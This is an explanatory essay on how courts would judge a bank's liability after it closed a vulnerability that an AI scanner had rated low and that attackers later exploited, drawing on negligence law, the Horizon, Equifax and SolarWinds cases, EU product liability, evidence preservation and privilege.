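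Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer had been operating properly before they could rely on its records. In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing the section. It thought that most computer errors were either obvious or the result of someone entering the wrong data. After the repeal, courts went back to an older presumption that a machine was working properly, which they had applied to devices such as traffic lights.

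At about the same time, the Post Office was introducing Horizon, an accounting system from the company that became Fujitsu's British arm. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often accused the sub-postmaster who ran the branch of theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data. The Post Office prosecuted about 700 of them itself.

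The presumption meant that a sub-postmaster who blamed the software had to point to evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held Horizon's fault records. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, challenged the system's reliability at her trial in 2010, and her defence sought more of its data. The jury convicted her of stealing nearly £75,000, and she went to prison while pregnant.

In December 2019, after more than 500 sub-postmasters had sued, the High Court found that Horizon contained bugs that could create false shortfalls. In April 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, mainly because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems. The presumption was therefore not the only cause of the injustice, but it let prosecutors start by assuming the figures were right, and it made the missing disclosure far more damaging.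 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in May 2024.

Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice consulted on reforming the presumption in criminal cases. It proposed separating evidence that software generates from material that a device merely records, such as photographs and text messages. A rating of "low" would count as software-generated evidence. When the consultation closed, the presumption was still in force and ministers had not chosen a replacement.

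If customers sued the bank in England over finding C, the presumption would help the bank show that its log recorded the model's response correctly, but shouldn't help it show that the response was right. A language model can run as its developer intended, on a working computer, and still give a dangerous flaw a low rating.

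## How courts judge the decision and what must be disclosed

Once a court has admitted the file on finding C, it must still decide whether the bank was careless in closing the finding. In a US negligence case, the customers must show that the bank owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused harm the law compensates. States differ on the first and third points, and some don't let people recover purely financial losses through negligence. The AI finding matters most to the second point, whether the bank took reasonable care.

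### The Learned Hand test

In January 1944 a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. When the dispute reached a federal appeals court as *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Hand compared the burden of the precaution (*B*) with the probability of an accident without it (*P*) and the size of the loss (*L*). The owner was careless if

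*B* < *P* × *L*.

The harbour was crowded in wartime, so an accident was fairly likely, and Hand concluded that someone should have been aboard during working hours.

Suppose fixing finding C would have cost the invented bank $20,000, including testing and downtime. If the flaw was real, there was a 1 per cent chance that attackers would use it within a year. Because the server exchanged files with the payments system, an attack would have cost the bank and its customers $10 million. The expected loss was then $100,000, five times the cost of the fix, so the bank should have fixed the flaw.

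The analyst may have assumed that the server was isolated and had little on it. With a 0.1 per cent chance of attack and a loss of $500,000, the expected loss is $500, so leaving the flaw alone would be sensible. In court, the two sides would therefore argue mostly about which assumptions a careful bank would have made on 3 March. The attack in November doesn't prove that 1 per cent was too low, though jurors who know about the attack may find that hard to accept.

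*L* includes harm to other people. If the bank counted only its own $1 million in costs, it would calculate an expected loss of $10,000 and wrongly leave the flaw open.

The customers can also choose which missed precaution to complain about. Adding a list of connected machines to the scanner's prompt would have cost very little and might have changed the rating. The missing list could be their best argument, because the bank can't reply that adding it was too expensive.

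Judges rarely give jurors the formula. They usually ask jurors what a reasonably careful person or company would have done. Nobody knows *P* precisely, but a rough calculation in the file would still help the bank by showing that somebody weighed the danger against the cost before the attack.

### How the model's precision changes the answer

The calculation so far assumes that the flaw was real, which the bank didn't know on 3 March. If only 27 per cent of the model's reports are real, the expected loss from an untested report falls from $100,000 to $27,000, which is still more than the cost of the fix. If only 5 per cent are real, roughly the rate curl's maintainers were seeing in mid-2025, the expected loss falls to $5,000, and fixing reported flaws without testing them first would cost more than it saved on average.

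The bank could also have tested the finding first. Suppose a test costs $1,000 and is always right. The table shows each approach's average net benefit per finding, compared with doing nothing.

| Precision | Fix without testing | Test first, and fix only if real |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $70,000 | $71,000 |
| 27% | $7,000 | $20,600 |
| 5% | −$15,000 | $3,000 |
| 1% | −$19,000 | −$200 |

Low precision therefore justifies testing a finding before fixing it, but not closing it without a test. With these numbers, testing is worthwhile unless fewer than about one report in 80 is real.

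The bank may answer that it had 3,000 findings and too few testers. That is a fair point, because the burden of testing finding C includes the other work the tester would have had to put off. A court could then ask how the bank ordered its queue. A flaw on a server that exchanges files with payments should have been near the front, but the bank put it at the back because of the model's rating.

### Whether failing to scan could be negligent

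A bank that never ran an AI scanner would have had no finding C to close. If attackers then exploited a flaw that a scanner would probably have reported, the bank's lawyers might argue that many similar banks didn't use an AI scanner either.

Hand rejected that kind of defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had warned of bad weather, but neither tug had a working receiver, and few tug owners supplied them. The court held that the tugs were unfit for the voyage without working receivers. Hand wrote that common practice is often reasonable, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device.

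Most of the cost of an AI scanner comes from testing its reports, whereas a radio was cheap and didn't give a captain thousands of false forecasts to investigate. Suppose a small bank would pay $200,000 a year to run a scanner and would receive 2,000 reports that cost $1,000 each to test, a total of $2.2 million. If scanning removed a 5 per cent annual chance of a $10 million loss, it would save an expected $500,000, so the bank could reasonably do without it. A more precise model that found the same real flaws in 300 reports would cost $500,000 in total, equal to the expected saving, and the decision would be close. For a large bank facing the same chance of a $100 million loss, scanning would be worth its cost even with the less precise model.

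By late 2026 the argument was already strong against the largest banks, because some of their competitors were using these models and New York's regulator had asked firms to consider whether they found flaws quickly enough. It was weaker against a small credit union with little software of its own, especially if its suppliers did the scanning. The models' precision will probably keep improving, so a decision not to scan, or to keep using an old model, needs a review date.

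*The T.J. Hooper* also limits how much following common practice can protect the invented bank. If every bank lets analysts close low-rated findings without testing them, that is evidence the practice is reasonable, but a court could still decide that the whole industry was careless.

### When a finding becomes knowledge

The law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. So when the analyst read finding C on 3 March, the bank knew that its scanner had reported a flaw. The bank can still say that it reasonably believed the flaw was minor, but not that it was unaware of the report.

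An unread finding probably gives nobody actual knowledge, because the model that produced it is neither an employee nor a person. The bank may still have constructive knowledge, meaning that it should have known. Either kind is enough for ordinary negligence. The distinction matters more for fraud or for punitive damages, which courts award to punish especially bad conduct.

It is harder to say whether thousands of untested reports put a bank on notice of every flaw in them. Customers would argue that they do, because each report gives the place in the code and explains the attack, and the bank paid for a tool to produce this information. They would also argue that allowing a bank to defend itself by leaving reports unopened would reward carelessness.

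The bank would reply that a warning is useful only if a careful reader can tell it from a false alarm. If 5 per cent of 3,000 reports describe real flaws, that is 150 reports, but their text may not distinguish them from the other 2,850. Treating every report as notice would also punish banks for scanning, because a bank that never scanned would be treated as knowing nothing.

Both arguments depend on precision, the share of reports that are real. At 5 per cent, the bank knows that there are about 150 real flaws among the reports and needs a sensible way to look for them, but it would be unfair to treat it as knowing about each one. At 90 per cent, about 2,700 of the reports are real, and calling a report "unverified" is a weak excuse because a careful reader would expect any given report to be true. What a report describes also matters. A claim that strangers can enter the payments service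 without a password calls for a quick check even if such claims are usually false.

Much of this argument wouldn't help the bank with finding C, because an analyst opened that report and wrote "Agree with model".

### What Equifax's warnings and scan proved

The 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit bureau, shows how a company's own records can establish that it had notice of a security flaw. On 7 March that year, the developers of Apache Struts, software for building websites, announced a critical flaw and released a fix. The Department of Homeland Security warned Equifax the next day. On 9 March Equifax sent the warning to more than 400 employees, and its policy required patching within 48 hours.

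Equifax did not patch the website where consumers disputed errors in their credit reports. It scanned its systems for the flaw on 15 March but did not find it. Congressional investigators later learned that the scanner had searched a top-level directory but not the subdirectory that held the flawed software. Attackers had access from May until the end of July and took data on about 147 million people.

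The clean scan gave Equifax little protection because the company already had a specific warning from another source. Investigators could also hold the company to a simple standard, its own 48-hour rule. A Senate subcommittee found a 2015 internal audit that listed more than 8,500 vulnerabilities staff had not fixed in time, so Equifax couldn't easily present the missed patch as an isolated mistake.

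In January 2019, a federal judge in Georgia let most of the consumers' negligence claims against Equifax go ahead. That July, the company agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with federal agencies, states and consumers, so no jury decided whether it had been negligent.

Scan B creates a similar danger for the invented bank. If a supplier had warned the bank about a flaw in the servers behind its website, a clean scan of the website alone would not show that the bank had dealt with the flaw. Missing a deadline in its own policy can also be evidence against the bank, so it should set deadlines it can meet and record the reason for each exception.

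### How the SEC used SolarWinds' internal records

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, sued the software company SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. Attackers had hidden malicious code in updates to the company's software, which thousands of customers installed. The SEC compared a security statement on the company's website with what employees had written privately. In a 2018 presentation, an engineer had called the set-up for remote access "not very secure". Employees wrote in an internal document in September 2020 that the volume of new security issues had "outstripped the capacity of Engineering teams to resolve" them, a problem that many security teams probably also had in 2026.

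A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024. Perkins Coie's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO* explains that the court found the company's other statements before the attack too vague to support a claim, and held that rules on internal accounting controls don't cover cybersecurity. The claim about the website statement survived. The court found that the SEC had adequately alleged that Brown had the state of mind required for fraud, and attributed that state of mind to the company. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so the court did not find that anyone had lied.

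The parties told the court in July 2025 that they had settled in principle, but the settlement never materialised, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025). On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the case with prejudice, so it can't bring the same claims again. SolarWinds and Brown paid nothing and gave up only possible claims against the government over the lawsuit. The SEC (2025) described the dismissal as an exercise of its discretion that "does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position on any other case".

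American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that some in the industry had feared the case would discourage security chiefs from documenting vulnerabilities. The fear was understandable, because the complaint quoted frank internal criticism at length. But the claim that survived depended on the discrepancy between those records and the public statement. A more modest public statement would have removed the discrepancy with no change to the internal records.

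The dismissal doesn't stop others from using a company's internal records against it either, because it binds only the SEC. Shareholders had already obtained a $26 million settlement from SolarWinds in 2022. If the invented bank told its customers that it promptly investigates every vulnerability, the customers' lawyers would cite "Not tested" in the file on finding C to contradict that statement.

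### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), requires an injured person to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. It counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date fixed by a correction in May 2026. The 1985 directive still governs older products.

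The directive would be little help to the customers in the invented case, even in the EU. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data they don't use professionally. Attackers who copy data don't destroy it. The bank's file-transfer software was also in use before December 2026.

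A company that sells home storage devices faces more legal risk. Suppose it starts selling a device in January 2027. In March, its AI scanner reports a flaw in the device's software, and an analyst closes the finding as low risk. In November, attackers use the flaw to erase customers' family photographs.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. Under Article 11(2), it can't use that defence if the defect comes from software, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe, and the software or update was within its control. It also can't reduce its liability by arguing that criminals did the damage, though a court may reduce it if a customer was at fault, for example by refusing to install an update.

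Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was within the manufacturer's control. Finding the flaw in March would defeat this defence. Not scanning wouldn't preserve it, because the test is objective and customers could argue that a widely available model would have found the flaw. EU countries can remove this defence, within limits.

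Customers would rarely have the scan records, but under Article 9, a customer who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can have the court order the company to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, so a million lines of raw log might not be enough.

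If the company doesn't disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. Once a defect is established, the court must also presume that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that kind of defect. Even if the company does disclose its evidence, the court must presume the defect, the causal link, or both, when the customer shows that what is presumed is likely but faces excessive technical difficulty in proving it. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

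It is less clear what happens if the company deleted the scan record before anyone complained. The company could argue that the record is no longer "at the defendant's disposal", so the presumption doesn't apply, and national courts will have to settle whether that is right. Customers generally have up to ten years from the date of sale to sue, so a company that deletes scan records after a year is taking a risk either way.

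A good explanation of why the analyst closed the finding helps the manufacturer less in a product defect case than in a negligence case, because the manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if the analyst's decision was reasonable.

### The duty to preserve prompts and outputs

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant records from the other, including records that hurt the other side's case. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what a court can do if a party has lost electronic records. The duty to keep those records comes from older case law, not from the rule itself (Grimm, 2015). When applying Rule 37(e), a judge works through five questions.

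1. Should the party have kept the record for litigation? The duty begins when a lawsuit becomes reasonably foreseeable, and it covers records that may be relevant. For finding C, that was probably when the bank discovered the attack in November.
2. Did the party lose the record because it failed to take reasonable steps? Reasonable doesn't mean perfect, and the effort should be in proportion to the case.
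3. Can the party restore or replace the record? If the provider still has a copy of the model's response, nothing is lost in the sense of the rule.
4. Did the loss harm the other side? If so, the judge can order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure the harm.
5. Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the record? Only then can the judge presume that the record was unfavourable, tell jurors that they may or must do so, or decide the case against that party.

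Suppose the provider deleted its copy of the response to finding C in early April, on its usual 30-day schedule. No lawsuit was foreseeable then, so the deletion alone would probably not lead to sanctions. New York's five-year retention rule doesn't automatically change that, because a separate legal duty to keep a record doesn't by itself create a duty to keep it for a particular lawsuit, according to *Amended Rule 37(e)*, a 2017 article in the journal *Judicature*. The regulator could still object to the deletion.

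In November the bank has to suspend routine deletion, a step lawyers call a litigation hold. It should tell the provider to do the same, because prompts and responses from October may be deleted within days. The hold should cover the scanner's settings, the alerts from around the time of the attack, chat messages between analysts, and any reruns of finding C after the attack, even those that rate the flaw as high.

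Equifax was slow to start saving employees' chat messages about its breach. The Senate subcommittee found that employees had discussed the breach on a chat system that didn't save messages by default, and that the company didn't change that setting until mid-September, about seven weeks after it discovered the attack.

Lost model output is unusually hard to replace because rerunning the model may give a different answer. If the bank loses an email, by contrast, the recipient may have a copy.

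At the fourth step, a judge could stop the analyst from testifying about what the missing response contained, or let the customers tell jurors about the loss. *Amended Rule 37(e)* describes a case in which a party could not offer testimony about what witnesses had seen in a missing part of a video. The severe sanctions at the fifth step require much more than carelessness. In *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), a dispute over a missing video of police using a Taser, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, held that they require proof that a party more likely than not intended to deprive the other side of the information. A court is less likely to find that intent if the data was deleted in good faith under a routine policy, and more likely to find it if an analyst cleared the scanner's history the day after the attack.

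### The order that OpenAI keep its chat logs

A dispute over chatbot records shows how far a preservation order can reach. The New York Times and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted ChatGPT's stored conversations as evidence that it reproduced their articles. In January 2025 the magistrate judge refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether the company could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete, and OpenAI didn't say that it would.

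On 13 May 2025, the magistrate judge in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025) ordered OpenAI to preserve and separate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. The district judge upheld the order in June, saying it was a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used the model to infringe copyright (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit*, 2025).

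The order also affected business customers. Lightcap (2025), in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, explains that it covered consumer accounts and ordinary use of OpenAI's programming interface, where the company normally deletes inputs and outputs after 30 days. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with a zero-retention agreement, whose prompts OpenAI never stores. If a bank had sent private source code through an ordinary account that summer, OpenAI could have had to keep the code for a lawsuit that didn't involve the bank.

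The two sides later agreed to end the order. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), signed in October, ended the duty to save new logs as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to a list of websites. The agreement did not change its duties under Rule 37(e).

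The magistrate judge then ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed, and refused to reconsider in December (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, 2025). In March 2026 the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

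In July the publishers asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations or compressed them so that nobody could search them, and that deletions continued after the court's order (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs and to treat it as established that the full logs would have shown systematic copying. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

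A bank should know which contract its scanner runs under. A zero-retention agreement keeps source code out of other people's lawsuits, but it may leave the bank with the only copy of the scanner's responses. Even if a provider is under a preservation order, the bank can't assume it would retrieve a particular response on request.

### When a security report is privileged

Some relevant documents stay private because they are privileged. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material prepared because of expected litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, so a bank can't hide a flaw by describing it to its lawyer.

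Finding C was never privileged, because the bank ran the scan for ordinary security reasons and no lawyer or lawsuit was involved. It is harder to determine whether the investigation after the attack is privileged.

In 2020, Capital One lost its argument that it could withhold a report on a data breach from customers who were suing it. An intruder had taken data on about 106 million people the year before. The bank already had an incident-response contract with the security firm Mandiant. After the breach, its outside lawyers signed a new agreement with Mandiant for much the same work, and Mandiant sent its report to the lawyers.

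The court ordered Capital One to hand over the report. Litigation was clearly coming, but the bank hadn't shown that the report would have been substantially different without the prospect of litigation. The bank first paid for the report from a retainer it had classified as a business expense, not a legal one. The report also went to about 50 employees, four regulators and an outside accountant, which suggested that the bank needed it for business purposes.

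Target did better in 2015. It had run two investigations after its breach, an ordinary one and one to help its lawyers prepare for lawsuits, and the court protected most of the second from disclosure. The invented bank could do the same if its two investigations really did different work. The ordinary report would explain how the attackers got in and what to repair, and the bank should expect to disclose it. The lawyers' report would assess how the bank might defend closing finding C. If the bank later relied on the lawyers' report to show that it had acted reasonably, it would probably have to disclose that report too.

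Using a chatbot for the lawyers' work adds a risk. Judge Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, considered about 31 documents that recorded a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude. Heppner knew he was under investigation and had used Claude to outline possible defences. He later gave the results to his lawyers, who hadn't asked him to use Claude.

Judge Rakoff ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected the exchanges. Claude isn't a lawyer, and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' conversations and disclose them to others, so Heppner couldn't reasonably expect confidentiality. His lawyers also hadn't directed him to use Claude to get legal advice, and sending them the documents afterwards couldn't make the documents privileged. The work-product claim failed because his lawyers had neither prepared nor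 requested the documents, and the documents didn't reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time. Rakoff added that if Heppner had entered privileged information from his lawyers, he had waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude.

Under the ruling, different facts could lead to a different result. Rakoff wrote that if the lawyers had directed the work, Claude "might arguably" have functioned like an expert who assists them. A business contract that forbids the AI provider from training on or disclosing the client's data would also weaken the court's reasoning on confidentiality. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* discusses the decision alongside *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which another court protected work product prepared with AI. *Warner* was a civil case, and the civil rule on work product covers material prepared by a party as well as by its lawyer.

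If the analyst asks a public chatbot in November whether closing finding C was a mistake, the customers will probably get to read the conversation. The bank should tell staff not to do this, and its lawyers should give written instructions for any AI analysis of the legal risk, which should be done through an account with confidentiality terms. These steps would not make the original scan privileged.

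### Whether fewer records mean less liability

A company's records can be used against it, so some managers will conclude that it is safest to record little. Investigators used Equifax's own audit against it, and the SEC quoted SolarWinds' engineers. In the invented case, the file is the easiest way for customers to prove that the bank heard about the flaw on 3 March.

As a rough illustration, suppose that a bank with no explanation on file loses half of its lawsuits over closed findings. Suppose also that a written reason lowers the chance of losing to 20 per cent if the decision was sound, but raises it to 80 per cent if the decision was careless. If 70 per cent of the decisions that reach court were sound, a bank with written reasons loses 38 per cent of its cases. If only 30 per cent were sound, it loses 62 per cent. Written reasons therefore help a bank that usually decides well and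 hurt one that doesn't. Lawsuits tend to follow attacks, so careless decisions probably make up a larger share of those that reach court than of those that don't.

Those numbers don't include several consequences of keeping sparse records. Regulators can penalise a bank for missing records even if no one attacks it, and courts can sanction it for destroying evidence once a lawsuit is foreseeable. A bank without records also can't look for other findings that it closed for the same bad reason, so it may be attacked again.

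Contrary to what the argument assumes, evidence that the bank knew about the flaw would probably survive without the explanation, whereas the analyst's reasons are recorded only if the analyst writes them down. The scanner logs the finding automatically, the provider may hold a copy, and the analyst can testify. Even without that evidence, an expert could trigger the flaw on a backup, and customers could argue that a careful bank would have found it.

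A bank can delete duplicates and drafts on a regular schedule until a lawsuit is foreseeable, and it can ask staff to record facts and reasons instead of jokes about how bad security is. But it should keep the explanation for a decision. If the only recorded reason is "Agree with model", the invented bank has dated proof that it knew about the finding, and its analyst must explain under oath, from memory, why the finding seemed safe to close.
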